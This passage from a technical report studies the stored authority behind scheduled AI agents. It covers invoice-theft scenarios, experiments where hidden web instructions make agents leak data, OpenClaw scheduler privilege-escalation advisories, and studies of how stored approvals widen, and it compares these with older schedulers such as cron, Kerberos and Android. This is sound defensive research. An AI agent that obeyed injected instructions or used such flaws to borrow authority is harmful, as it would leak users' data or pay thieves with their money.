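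In a prompt injection attack, an email might tell the agent to forward all the month's invoices to an outside address, and the agent might obey. The user is allowed to forward their own mail, so the strict definition of a confused deputy doesn't apply. Locking the email wouldn't help, since nobody changes it after the agent reads it. But Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, use the term confused deputy for attacks like this. They write that the agent serves the right principal but can't reliably tell what that principal intended, whereas in the classical problem it is unclear which principal the deputy is serving.

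In one study, an agent running on a small open model summarised web pages that contained hidden instructions to send private data to an attacker. It contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks the summary gave no sign of this. The rates probably don't carry over to commercial products, because the private data was placed directly in the model's context and there were few safeguards. The comparison of defences is more informative. In a smaller test where every undefended run leaked data, 67% of attacks still succeeded when the model was told not to follow instructions from web content, and none succeeded when the agent was restricted to a list of permitted destinations.

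A list of permitted recipients would likewise stop the agent from forwarding the invoices. More generally, Lan and colleagues propose tracking which parts of an agent's request come from outside text, so that the system can block the request or ask the user if such text reaches a sensitive tool. David C favours the even simpler rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. That would stop the forwarding, but also the whole invoice job, because the suppliers who write the invoices have no right to spend the user's money.

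The next table classifies these variants using the strict definition of a confused deputy. It also includes the original theft and the disputed invoice, which resembles the commit example.

| Variant of the invoice job | Confused deputy? | Time-of-check flaw? | Prompt injection? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A junior employee uses the finance login | Yes | No | No | Use the employee's own permissions |
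| An import changes the account after the check | No | Yes | No | Pay the account the agent checked |
| An email orders the agent to forward invoices | No | No | Yes | Restrict recipients and track outside text |
| A setting also pays a disputed invoice | No | No | No | Examine the effects before approving |
| A stranger's email gives a false account number | No | No, unless the job had a checked number | Depends on the definition | Confirm new accounts with the supplier |

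One incident can also have several of these flaws. MITRE describes a program with full administrator rights that checks whether an ordinary user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. If the user replaces the file with a link to a protected one between those steps, the program writes to the protected file. The swap exploits a time-of-check flaw, and the program is a confused deputy because it has a right that the user lacks. With an agent, the incident could involve prompt injection as well, if the swap happened because an email told the agent to edit the supplier list.

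Calling every case a confused deputy wouldn't simplify matters much. MITRE notes that the term could arguably cover most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, because the attacked program usually already has the authority to do the damage. A term that broad doesn't indicate whether to pass on an identity, lock a file or track outside text.

The theft of 15 June is the hardest variant to classify. It could count as prompt injection under *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, although the email contained a false fact and no order, which suggests otherwise. The paper counts any input that caused an action as an instruction, and that includes the new account number. The classification then depends on whether the resulting action served the user's task. The theft was prompt injection if the task was to settle a debt, but not if it was only to pay the invoices that arrived.

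The framework gives two conflicting answers for a similar case, in which an agent is ordering ingredients and text on a recipe page tells it which of the user's payment methods to use. Its discussion of the case calls this a security violation, even though the order serves the task, because only the user should choose how to pay. But its overall formula accepts instructions from an outside source whenever the action serves the task, so the same purchase would be allowed. Whether the false account number is allowed also depends on which answer a designer follows.

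The theft was not a time-of-check flaw either. The user never saw an account number on 1 June, so there was no earlier check to go out of date. If the grant had recorded each supplier's account number, the job could have paused until someone confirmed the new number with the supplier.

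## What did older schedulers teach about authority that is used later?

Programmers dealt with stored authority decades before anyone connected a language model to a scheduler. A job that runs at night needs permission to read files or use services, and the person who gave that permission has usually gone home. The system has to store the permission until the job runs, and the files, accounts and programs the job depends on can all change before then.

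Unix, Windows, Kerberos, Android and Amazon's cloud have different ways of handling authority that is used later. In all of them, somebody normally writes the action down in advance, as a command or a message, so the designers could concentrate on protecting that text and the right to run it. Some of the older precautions work much less well for an AI agent, because its user writes down a goal rather than a specific action.

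### Cron and at: jobs that run as their owners

Unix has two traditional schedulers. `cron` runs jobs repeatedly from a table of times and commands called a crontab, and `at` runs a job once. Both rely on a daemon, a background program, to start jobs after their owners have logged out. The daemon usually runs as root, the account that can do anything on the machine. According to the Linux manual page *crontab(5)*, each user can have a crontab, and its commands run under its owner's account. The user doesn't give the daemon any authority to hold while the job waits, because the daemon can already act as any user and uses the file's owner to choose the account.

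Anyone who can change a crontab can run commands as its owner, so it matters who can write to the file. According to *CRON(8)*, the manual for cron in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, root must own the system-wide crontab, and neither its group nor other users may have permission to write to it. Another version of cron, described by Vixie, Mašláňová and colleagues (2013) in *cron(8)*, applies a similar rule to every crontab but has an option to turn it off.

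These rules protect the list of commands, but a command often names a program stored somewhere else. In *Cron security hole; admins take note*, Silverstein (1983) warned other administrators to secure every directory in the path to each program cron ran, as well as the crontab and its directory. Otherwise, someone could rename a directory and put a different program at the original path, and cron would run it with root's privileges.

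Silverstein included a short script that collected everything in the crontab that looked like a file path and listed who could write to each part of the path. An administrator then had to check the list for anything suspicious. The script covered only files named in the crontab, so if one of those programs started another, the administrator had to trace that separately.

Farmer and Spafford (1990) automated a similar check in *The Cops Security Checker System*. Their tool, COPS, looked for common Unix security mistakes, including files that `cron` ran and any user could change. Over half the systems they tested had problems that could give an intruder root's privileges, though they don't report how many of these involved `cron`. They recommended running COPS regularly, through `cron` or `at`, because a new hole could appear at any time. They also warned that an intruder could edit the list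 of files COPS checked.

A scheduled job can be dangerous even when nobody has tampered with it. Debian's *CVE-2015-1336* records a flaw in a daily cleanup job for the software that manages manual pages. The job changed file ownership unsafely, which let someone with access to the limited "man" account gain further privileges. Checking that only root could edit the job wouldn't have prevented this, because the job's own commands caused the problem.

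The `at` command fixes more of the job in advance than `cron` does. According to *AT(1P)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, it keeps the environment variables (settings that programs read), working directory and default file permissions as they were when the user submitted the job. If the user later changes the list of directories searched for programs, the waiting job still uses the old list. But `at` saves only the list, so if someone replaces a program in one of those directories, the job runs the replacement. The job also loses access to any files the user had open and has to reopen them by name, and by then the name may lead to a different file.

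Some early versions of `at` had a more basic flaw. *How To Write a Setuid Program* (Bishop, 1987) explains that `at` stored each job as a file in a holding area called a spool directory, and a daemon ran it later. The daemon assumed that the file's owner had requested the job. If another user could write to the file, they could fill it with their own commands, and the daemon would run them with the owner's privileges, even if the owner had never scheduled anything. Like Hardy's compiler, the daemon had enough authority to act for several people but too little information about which of them had made the request.

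Toxen (1984), in *Bugs in the "at" command*, recommended closing the spool directory to ordinary users and letting the `at` program add jobs for them, which required no code changes. Bishop proposed that `at` record who submitted each job, and when, in a protected log. The daemon would check each file against the log before running it and refuse any that `at` hadn't put in the spool directory.

Bishop's log is an early example of a grant, and the daemon's comparison is a binding. A similar log for the invoice job would confirm that the user submitted the prompt on 1 June, but it wouldn't cover the new account number, which arrived later.

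Bishop also describes how changing the list of directories a privileged program searches can make it run a substitute program, and recommends giving the full path of every program. Wang's false "cat" command used the same kind of substitution almost forty years later. A full path would probably have stopped it, as long as nobody could tamper with the directories along that path, a risk Silverstein warned about.

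Some files an agent depends on can have the same protection as a script that cron runs. For example, the owner of OpenClaw's file of standing orders can limit who can write to it. But an inbox has to accept mail from strangers, so applying Silverstein's rule to everything the agent reads would stop the agent from receiving any invoices.

### The Windows Task Scheduler: acting as the wrong user

Windows has several ways to give a scheduled task its authority. In one, the user supplies a password when registering the task, and Windows uses it to log on later. In another, Service For User, Windows stores no password, but Microsoft notes that the task can't use the network or open encrypted files. That restriction would be acceptable for a job that tidies local files, but an agent that pays invoices needs the network.

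With either method, the task starts only if the user has the right to log on for batch jobs, according to Microsoft's *Security Contexts for Tasks*. An administrator can therefore keep a waiting task from starting by removing that right. In Windows Server 2003, even a routine password change could interfere with a job, and Microsoft's *Task Scheduler and security* told users to update their scheduled tasks if a network account's password changed.

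CVE-2018-8440 was a flaw in the Windows service that manages scheduled tasks, not in how the tasks logged on. The service runs as SYSTEM, the account with the highest privileges on a Windows machine. Zuckerbraun (2019) explains in *Exploiting the Windows Task Scheduler Through CVE-2019-1069* that ordinary users can create tasks through this service, but only tasks that run with their own credentials. Users could also ask the service to change the permissions on a task's file, and it did so with SYSTEM's authority instead of theirs.

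The difference might not have mattered much for an ordinary task file, but Windows lets one file have several names, called hard links, so an apparent task file could be another name for a protected system file. When a user asked the service to change the permissions on the task file, the service changed them on the system file, which the user could then replace. As at Tymshare, a user with few rights supplied a name and a program with many rights acted on it.

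A researcher known as SandboxEscaper published the flaw, with working attack code, on 27 August 2018, before Microsoft had a fix. Attackers were soon using it, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Windows task scheduler contains a local privilege escalation vulnerability* (2018). The center also described an unofficial stopgap that restricted access to the folder containing the task files, similar to Toxen's fix for `at`. The stopgap blocked the attacks in the center's tests but reportedly broke jobs created through the scheduler's older interface.

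The standard protection against this kind of flaw is impersonation, where a service temporarily takes on the requester's identity. The operating system then checks the action against the requester's permissions. Tymshare's "switch hats" call worked much the same way.

Kolsek (2018), in *How We Micropatched a Publicly Dropped 0day in Task Scheduler (CVE-2018-8440)*, describes an attempt to fix the flaw without Microsoft's source code. Kolsek's company, 0patch, makes small unofficial security patches. Its researchers expected to find that the faulty function never used impersonation, but they found that it started impersonation only after changing the file's permissions.

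The researchers moved the start of the impersonation earlier, but the attack still worked. The function had a second piece of code that changed permissions, possibly as a fallback, and it ran after the impersonation had ended. Once they corrected both places, Windows denied the request. Microsoft released its own fix on 11 September, and Kolsek's *Comparing Our Micropatch With Microsoft's Official Patch For CVE-2018-8440* (2018) found that it did the same thing as theirs.

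Microsoft's programmers evidently knew that this function had to act as the caller at some point, but they made it do so in the wrong lines of code. Switching identities is risky because a programmer has to get it right for every operation, and the program keeps working normally if they miss one.

They missed another flaw in the same service, CVE-2019-1069, which Microsoft fixed in June 2019. It involved moving tasks from an old folder to a new one. Zuckerbraun explains that the service gave each task's owner full control of the moved file, again using SYSTEM's authority. A link could again redirect the change to a protected file. According to Zuckerbraun, flaws of this kind had existed since Windows XP, which came out in 2001.

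In both attacks, the service made the mistake while handling a request to edit or move a task, and neither attack depended on a task doing anything wrong when it ran. An agent's scheduler also has to save, edit and reassign jobs, so it could make the same mistake by letting someone change a colleague's job. Impersonation works well for edit requests because they are complete when the scheduler receives them. It works less well for the job's later actions, as the invoice theft showed.

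### Kerberos: tickets that start out invalid

Kerberos is a network login system from MIT's Project Athena, a computing project. A central server, the key distribution center, issues tickets that users present to services such as a file server to prove who they are. A batch job waits in a queue and runs unattended, so it needs a ticket that will work when its turn comes. The simplest solution would be to leave a valid ticket in the queue. *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005), the specification of the current version, describes this as dangerous because the longer the ticket sits there, the more chance a thief has to steal it.

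Kerberos therefore offers postdated tickets, which work as follows:

1. When the user submits the job, their software asks the central server for a ticket with a start time in the future.
2. The server issues the ticket but marks it invalid, and every service must reject a ticket with that mark.
3. After the start time, the software that runs the job sends the ticket back to the central server for validation.
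4. The server checks that the start time has passed and that the ticket isn't on a "hot-list" of cancelled tickets. If both checks pass, it issues a valid ticket.

A thief who copies the ticket from the queue can't use it before the start time. If someone reports the theft before then, the server refuses to validate the ticket, so it never becomes usable. The job also fails, but the user can submit it again with a new ticket.

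Neuman allows further limits on old consent. The central server can restrict how far ahead a ticket may start. Each ticket records when the user originally logged in, so a service can reject all postdated tickets or accept them only for a certain time after that login. For instance, a payment service could accept a ticket if the user logged in last week but refuse it if the login was last year.

The hot-list protects a ticket only until the central server validates it. After that, services accept the ticket without contacting the server, so a thief can use it until it expires, even if someone reports the theft. Cancelling a ticket in one organisation may also have no effect in another that accepts its tickets, unless the two share the list.

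A postdated ticket suits a job that runs once. For longer use, Kerberos has renewable tickets, which expire quickly unless the central server extends them, up to a final deadline. The server may consult the hot-list at each renewal. Software could instead request a new short-lived ticket whenever it needed one, but Neuman points out that it would then need continuing access to the user's secret key, which would be an even greater risk. The server won't renew an expired ticket, so a weekly job could rely on a renewable ticket only if something renewed it between runs.

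The account behind a job can also change. Neuman warns administrators not to reuse the name of a deleted account too soon. If an old permission still mentions that name, the new account holder inherits that permission. This is easier to overlook when a job waits for months, because the person who gave the permission may have left long before anyone notices.

Kerberos cannot check whether a job is still the one the user intended. Neuman says that a ticket proves only who someone is, and that each service must decide separately what that person may do. The central server never receives the job's commands, so the ticket still validates if someone edits the script in the queue. It would also have validated on the morning of 15 June, because the person who sent the false account number hadn't stolen a ticket and the user had no theft to report.

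Even so, the second visit to the central server is useful for an agent's job. If the user learns on Sunday that a login has leaked, they can cancel Monday's run without finding every copy of the login. This works for any kind of job if someone notices the problem in time.

### Android: messages with blanks in them

Android apps request actions by sending messages called intents. An app can create a PendingIntent, a token that lets another app or part of the system send a particular intent later as if the creator had sent it. For example, a calendar app can give one to Android's alarm service so that a reminder appears at nine o'clock. The alarm service doesn't need the calendar app's permissions, because Android carries out the action with the calendar app's identity and permissions.

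The app holding the token may be able to change the message, or intent, that it sends. Android Developers' *Pending intents* warns that if the creator leaves some fields empty, such as which app should receive the intent, a malicious app can fill them in. Pinelli's *Make mutable PendingIntent explicit*, a note attached to a change in Android's code, explains that attackers can alter the intent to make something different happen on behalf of the app that created it.

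The invoice theft was very similar, except that the blank was an account number and the stranger filled it in by email.

Android's main remedy is a setting that makes the token immutable, so that its holder can send the message but can't add to it. Before Android 12, tokens were changeable by default, so programmers could easily forget this setting. Apps built for Android 12 or later must specify whether a token is changeable or immutable, and Google recommends immutable in almost all cases. A copy of Android's source code published by the e Foundation shows that the rule depends on the version an app was built for, so updating a phone doesn't by itself bring older apps under it.

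Android 12 still allowed changeable tokens because some features need them. When a messaging app lets people reply from a notification, it creates the token before anyone has typed the reply, so it has to leave a blank for the text. Almost every detail of an agent's action is also filled in later. If the user had fixed the supplier, the invoice, the amount and the account on 1 June, they could have scheduled an ordinary bank transfer instead of using an agent.

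Google later introduced a compromise that is more useful for agents. According to Pinelli's note, apps built for Android 14 can't create a changeable token unless the intent inside it names its recipient. The app can still leave other details open, but a stranger can't choose where the message goes. For the invoice job, the equivalent would be to fix each supplier's account number on 1 June and leave the amount and date to the agent.

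An immutable token can still be used repeatedly. Android Developers warns that an app can trigger the same PendingIntent again unless the programmer has limited it to one use. This limit is hard to apply to the invoice job, which has to run every Monday but should pay each invoice only once. A one-use limit on the whole job would stop it after the first week. The limit has to apply to each invoice, but most of the invoices didn't exist yet on 1 June.

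### EventBridge Scheduler: restricting who can use a role

EventBridge Scheduler is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud service that calls other AWS services at set times. To allow this, a customer creates a role, a set of permissions that a trusted service can take on temporarily. The role stays in the customer's account while the job waits. When the job is due, the scheduler takes on the role and makes the call.

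AWS's *Confused deputy prevention in EventBridge Scheduler* describes a risk that arises because all customers use the same scheduler. If a role trusts the scheduler without further conditions, another customer might get the scheduler to use that role for them. Checking the scheduler's identity doesn't prevent this, because the request comes from the scheduler whichever customer is behind it.

AWS recommends adding two conditions to the role. The first limits it to requests that the scheduler makes for a particular customer account. The second limits it to requests from a particular schedule group, which is a collection of schedules within that account. A request made for another customer then fails, even though it comes from the real scheduler.

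The condition that restricts the role has to refer to a schedule group. AWS warns customers not to use the name of a single schedule or a name prefix that several schedules share, although restricting the role to one schedule might seem safer. AWS gives no reason on the page.

As a result, the condition can't distinguish between two jobs in the same group. Suppose a company groups a payroll job with a job that deletes old records, and each has its own role. If someone mistakenly gives the deletion job the payroll role, the condition won't prevent the mistake. The company could avoid this by putting the payroll job in its own group, which would have almost the same effect as restricting the role to one schedule.

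The conditions also don't control what a job does. Within the limits of the role's permissions, the customer chooses which service to call and what input to send. For an ordinary job, those choices usually describe the action well enough. But if the schedule starts an agent, the input may be a prompt such as "pay approved suppliers' invoices". Even if the scheduler takes on the right role for the right customer and delivers the saved prompt unchanged, the agent can still pay a thief.

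### Which lessons carry over to agents

Jobs in the older systems weren't always fully specified in advance either. A crontab could name a script that someone later rewrote, and a PendingIntent could have blank fields. But administrators could lock the script and programmers could fill in the fields, usually without making the job useless. An agent's user can specify in advance only the details they already know.

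The precautions from older schedulers that apply best to scheduled AI agents are those that protect things that already exist when the user sets up the job, such as the prompt, the owner's account and the login. Precautions that depend on knowing the action in advance apply only in part.

| Lesson | Where it comes from | What carries over to agents | What fails when the action isn't known in advance |
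|---|---|---|---|
| Record who submitted the job and check the record before running it | The at command | The scheduler can check that the owner saved this prompt | The record doesn't cover details that arrive later, such as a new account number |
| Protect every file the job relies on | Cron | Owners can lock instruction files, skills and scripts | An inbox or public issue tracker has to accept text from strangers |
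| Act with the permissions of whoever made the request | CVE-2018-8440 | This protects shared agents and requests to edit jobs | The owner may have permission to do the harmful thing |
| Keep authority inactive until the job starts, and let people cancel it | Kerberos | This works for any job, whatever the agent does | Someone has to notice a problem before the job starts |
| Fill in the details before handing over authority | PendingIntent | Users can fix details they know, such as permitted recipients | Fixing every detail would leave the agent nothing to decide |
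| Limit an approval to one use | PendingIntent | This suits a job that should act only once | A recurring job needs a limit for each invoice or message, and most don't exist yet |
| Restrict which jobs can use a role | EventBridge Scheduler | Each sensitive job can have its own role and group | The right job can use the right role for the wrong action |

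## What has gone wrong in agent products and in tests?

In 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed several flaws that let people reach its scheduler without permission, or use the scheduler to reach other tools. As with the Windows Task Scheduler, the software carried out a request with more authority than the requester had.

These flaws are direct evidence about agent schedulers. Most of the other evidence concerns agents that store a person's approval and reuse it later. Scheduled jobs also depend on stored approvals, but the researchers who studied those agents didn't test a scheduler, so applying their results to scheduled jobs takes some inference.

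### Borrowed authority in OpenClaw's scheduler

Several people with different permissions can use one OpenClaw installation. When the flaws described below were discovered, some tools were reserved for the owner, including the scheduler and the tool that controls the gateway, OpenClaw's central program. In each case, someone with fewer permissions got OpenClaw to use authority they lacked.

| Flaw | Who lacked the authority | What they lacked | What supplied it | Fixed in version |
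|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-jr6x-2q95-fh2g | Operators with write access | Use of the scheduler and gateway tools | An agent run | 2026.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-41359 | Operators with write access | Administrator settings for Telegram and saved jobs | The part of OpenClaw that sends messages | 2026.3.28 |
| CVE-2026-53814 | Callers with a hook token | Tools reserved for the owner | A program that ran the agent with the owner's authority | 2026.5.20 |
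| CVE-2026-62202 | Lower-trust callers | Tools for running commands | An isolated scheduled job | 2026.6.9 |

The flaw fixed in OpenClaw 2026.3.1 is the most similar to the one in Hardy's compiler. Operators with write access weren't supposed to use the scheduler, but they could start an agent run that used it for them, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's authorization mismatch allowed write-scope agent runs to reach owner-only tools* (2026). OSV is a public database of flaws in open-source software. The developers fixed this by applying the owner-only rule during agent runs as well.

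The developers had tried to enforce that rule less than two weeks earlier, after a related flaw. OSV attributes that flaw partly to owner-only checks that relied on tool names and didn't work consistently on every route to a tool. The developers marked the scheduler as owner-only and moved the checks into one place, but agent runs still got around them. Even after the March fix, operators with write access could change the settings of saved jobs by another route (OSV, *Privilege Escalation via operator.write to Admin-Class Telegram Config and Cron Persistence*, 2026).

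Microsoft's Task Scheduler had a similar problem, where one function changed file permissions in two places. A rule about who may use a scheduler must be enforced on every route to it, and an agent adds routes because people can ask it to use any of its tools. Unauthorised access to a scheduler can also do more lasting damage than access to most tools, since one request can create a job that runs every night.

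CVE-2026-53814 involved hooks, which let another program start an agent run by sending OpenClaw a request with a secret token. OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.20* (2026) reports that these runs should have had limited authority but could receive the owner's authority over connected tools. According to the advisory text in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, this could happen when the run used one of the command-line programs supplied with OpenClaw. The original report showed the flaw being used to change the scheduler's saved state, so a token meant for starting one run could also affect later runs.

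The flaw existed only where the owner had turned hooks on, and the caller still needed a valid token. OpenClaw's developers released the fix and advised owners to keep tokens secret, restrict network access to hooks and turn hooks off when they aren't needed.

In CVE-2026-62202, isolated scheduled jobs in OpenClaw let lower-trust callers regain command-running tools they weren't allowed to use, according to OSV's *OpenClaw 2026.6.1 < 2026.6.9 Privilege Escalation via Cron* (2026). An isolated job starts each run with a new session, and OpenClaw deliberately drops some settings from earlier conversations, including raised privileges. That is a sensible precaution, but a new session can also lose restrictions.

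The record doesn't explain exactly how the flaw worked. The release notes for the fixed version, 2026.6.9, list a change to "preserve scheduled turn tool policy", which suggests that limits on a caller's tools hadn't carried over to the scheduled run. If so, the flaw resembles Surapani and colleagues' example of the finance helper that never received the read-only limit. The first affected version was 2026.6.1, so an update may have introduced the flaw, as happened at Tymshare.

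Another scheduler flaw was a labeling error. OpenClaw can pass a scheduled run's output to the user's main session. Before version 2026.4.20, output from runs triggered by an outside web request could appear there as a trusted system event, according to OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.20* (2026). An outsider's text could therefore gain credibility by passing through a scheduled job. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity and notes that it didn't directly bypass any tool restrictions, though it could strengthen a prompt injection.

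The four flaws in the table are confused deputies in the strict sense, so limiting each run to the requester's own permissions would prevent them. The records contain no reports of anyone using these flaws in a real attack. Their severity scores, from 7.1 to 8.7 out of 10, reflect how serious an attack could be, not how often attacks happen.

According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, a scheduled job's connected tools now keep only the authority they had when someone created or reauthorised the job, and OpenClaw checks that authority against current policy at every run. Some older jobs need a one-time edit or a new authorisation to keep this access. When an administrator manages jobs through an agent in OpenClaw's control panel, each operation uses a permission that works once and expires after 60 seconds. OpenClaw says this permission doesn't replace the job's own limits.

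### Seventeen approvals that didn't cover the action

The scheduler flaws let people do things they had no permission to do. In other cases, someone with permission approved one action and the agent carried out another. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published flaws of this kind in OpenClaw, Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The vendors have fixed all of them. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the product kept using an approval after something had changed.

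Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory had to name a fixed version, an approval or similar permission, and a lasting effect outside that permission. The rules excluded mistakes in interpreting a command's text, forged approvals, approvals an agent gave itself, and actions that ran without approval. Santos-Grueiro also left out four advisories whose meaning was open to dispute.

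These are the five flaws in which something changed:

| Product | What the person approved | What changed before the action | What the fix checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A connection to an outside tool | The command stored in that connection | Whether the entry has changed, in which case Cursor asks again |
| OpenClaw | Running a script | The script's contents | Whether the script matches a copy from the time of approval |
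| OpenClaw | A command | The list of directories searched for programs | Whether the name still leads to the approved program |
| OpenClaw | A working directory | Where a link to that directory led | Whether the directory is a link |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting to run on another machine | OpenClaw's policy, which had become stricter | Whether current policy allows the action |

The waiting action most resembles a scheduled job. Someone approved it, the rules became stricter while it waited, and OpenClaw ran it anyway. OpenClaw now checks the rules when it hands the action to the other machine, but that machine runs it later, so the rules could still change in between.

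Several of the 12 flaws that needed no change involved standing rules. OpenClaw fixed three of these in version 2026.8.1:

- Choosing "Always allow" for one exact command also allowed the same program to run with different arguments.
- A reusable approval for a command in one directory also worked in another.
- A standing approval for file transfers on one machine also worked on a different machine.

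Scheduled jobs rely on approvals like these, so flaws in standing rules are probably the most relevant to them, although Santos-Grueiro doesn't make that connection.

In other cases, users couldn't see everything they were approving. Cursor's installation screen hid part of a command, and OpenClaw's approval screen left out some arguments. In Claude Code, by contrast, a user could approve one fixed version of a plug-in but get the latest code from a branch with the same name.

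Vendors classified four of the five flaws in the table as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, but none of the other 12, so a search for only that label would have missed most of these failures. A check for changes wouldn't have caught the 12 either, because the approval and the action didn't match from the start.

The count of 17 doesn't show how often approvals fail, because it includes only flaws that someone found, reported and fixed, and nobody counted the approvals that worked. Thirteen of the 17 are from OpenClaw, which could mean that it had more flaws, that more people examined it or that its developers published more advisories. Choosing which advisories to include also took judgement. When Santos-Grueiro had an AI agent apply the same rules to the 17 advisories and the four disputed ones, it agreed on 18 of the 21.

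*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes two Claude Code flaws that the rule against actions without an approval would presumably prevent. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Versions before 1.0.111 could run the project's code before the user answered. A later flaw, fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious project send out data, including the user's key for Anthropic's service, before the user confirmed their trust.

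Some tools omit the later check by design. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit, both used to build agents, run an approved action without rechecking the approval policy or outside conditions. That may be acceptable when the action follows the approval within seconds. A developer using either one to build a scheduled agent would have to add a check for anything that might change while the job waited.

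Older automation software has had this problem too. Santos-Grueiro cites a 2024 flaw in Jenkins, a server that runs jobs for software teams. The flaw let people rerun a script after someone had withdrawn its approval.

### How quickly stored approvals add up

Santos-Grueiro's cases show that one approval can cover too much. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how many approvals a person builds up through ordinary work. They studied the source code of eight coding agents, then compared four that turn a person's answer into a rule for later: Goose, Gemini CLI, Codex and OpenCode.

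For each product, they worked out which rules would remain after a series of harmless tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for testing agents. They then applied the rules to actions from other tasks. Their measure is

$$\Pr[M(G_h,a)=\text{allow} \mid M(G_0,a)\neq\text{allow}].$$

Here $a$ is a later action, $G_h$ is the set of rules saved after $h$ tasks, $G_0$ is the starting state with no saved rules, and $M$ is the product's decision. The result is the share of actions that would have needed approval at the start but can now run without it.

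| Product | What a saved approval records | Share that can run unasked after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool, such as "shell" | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the command, such as "chmod" | 84% |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after one task, while Gemini CLI went from 12% after one task to 44% after two. Saving an approval for Gemini CLI to use `chmod` on one note also lets it use `chmod` on other files. Goose keeps even less detail, so saving an approval for one shell command allows all of them. One task was probably enough for Goose because Terminal-Bench tasks take place on the command line. Its share would presumably rise more slowly in work that involved more kinds of tools.

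These figures show how soon a person can lose the chance to notice an unusual action. With Goose, that happened after one task, when the user had seen very little of what the agent might do later. The figures don't measure harm, because the later actions came from ordinary tasks and a user who saves an approval usually wants similar actions to run without another prompt.

The low share for Codex is only partly reassuring, because one rule can allow many kinds of action. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Codex saves a rule that allows any command beginning with "python3". This rule covers few of the commands in the test, but a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. Codex also applies its saved rules in other projects, because the rules don't record the project or the reason for the approval. OpenCode limits its rules to one project, yet the two products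 had almost the same share.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks, which succeeded less often as stored approvals became narrower and never succeeded when each approval applied only to the task it was given for. With approvals that narrow, the person has to approve the same action again for each new task. If every Monday's run of a scheduled job counts as the same task, the approval carries over to the next week, along with any mistake in it. If each run counts as a new task, the job has to wait every Monday for someone to approve it.

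Zhang and colleagues mention scheduled agents as a particular concern but didn't test any. Some companies encourage people to store approvals for scheduled jobs. Snowflake, a data company, advises users who set up a recurring job for its agent to run it once and approve any permission prompts, so that "future runs don't stall". The user gives those approvals while watching a single run. If the scheduler also shares stored approvals with the user's ordinary sessions, clicking "Always allow" in one of those sessions could widen what the job may do, as with the builder's deposit.

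### Changes between a check and an action

Lilienthal and Hong's August 2025 work came earlier and dealt with much shorter delays. They adapted their 66 tasks from an existing set of agent tests and tried three defences, all with GPT-4o, which companies have since replaced with much stronger models.

One defence rewrote the user's request to encourage the agent to check and act in a single step, or to check again immediately before acting. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the original requests were so specific that, even after rewriting, the agent had few other ways to do the task.

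Another defence monitored the order of the agent's tool calls and stopped the agent when it detected a risky pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the tests' reference solutions but only 14% in the sequences the agent planned itself. The monitor relied on general descriptions of the tools, so it couldn't take the user's request into account. It was also designed to alert the user when it stopped a call, which would be little use if a scheduled task ran while the user was asleep.

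The last defence, which joined the two calls into one operation, works best when the agent doesn't need to reason about what it has read. If an agent looks up an account number and pays that account in one step, the number can't change in between, but the agent also can't check whether the number looks wrong before it pays.

Together, the three defences reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, so the result could have changed considerably if the model had acted differently in a few runs. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable when only 12% of the runs were. They counted opportunities for an attack but didn't test how often an attacker could have used one.

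This was an early result, and there is now better evidence that such flaws occur in real products. In all four advisories that vendors put in this category, Cursor or OpenClaw failed to detect a change made between an approval and an action. Santos-Grueiro has also run a larger study, using five models, of what agents do when someone withdraws an approval or changes a relevant fact during a task.

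All of this work involves changes while an agent is working or an approved action is waiting. No study here follows a scheduled job for several weeks while its files, accounts and incoming messages change, as happened in the invoice example. Such a test could start with the same job and approvals each time, vary only the length of the wait, and count how many of the resulting actions the user would still accept.

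## Would capabilities remove the confusion?

Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references. With them, Tymshare's compiler would have kept a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would have opened a file using their own rights and handed the compiler the resulting capability. A customer who couldn't write to BILL or STAT would have had no capability for that file to hand over. The compiler would no longer have had to check file names or choose whose authority to use, and nobody would have had to tell it which files were sensitive.

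When a Unix program opens a file, the operating system gives it a descriptor, a reference to the open file that the program can use or pass on. Miller and colleagues consider descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. A compiler that accepted a descriptor instead of a file name would have been safe from the trick that destroyed the billing records.

### Why access lists can't do the same

Many computer scientists have thought of access lists and capabilities as two ways to store the same information, a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and permissions in the cells. An access list stores a column, which shows who may use one file, while a capability system stores a row, which shows what one user or program may use. Miller and colleagues accept that both can record the same permissions at a given moment, but argue that the table leaves out how programs refer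 to files and how permissions change.

An access list is kept with the file, so a program needs some other way to identify the file, usually a file name, which anyone can type whether or not they have a right to the file. In a capability system, the reference to the file is also the permission, so any request that names a file also carries the right to it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no access-list system can have it.

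Access lists also have to name the people or programs they let in. Keeping an up-to-date list of thousands of short-lived programs is difficult, so in practice the lists name user accounts, and every program a person runs gets that person's rights. A capability system can give each running program its own set of rights. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a proposal from the security company Semgrep, applies this to agents. An agent summarising a quarter's reports would get a capability to read that folder for five minutes. If a report contained an instruction to delete files, the agent couldn't carry it out, because it would have no capability for deleting anything.

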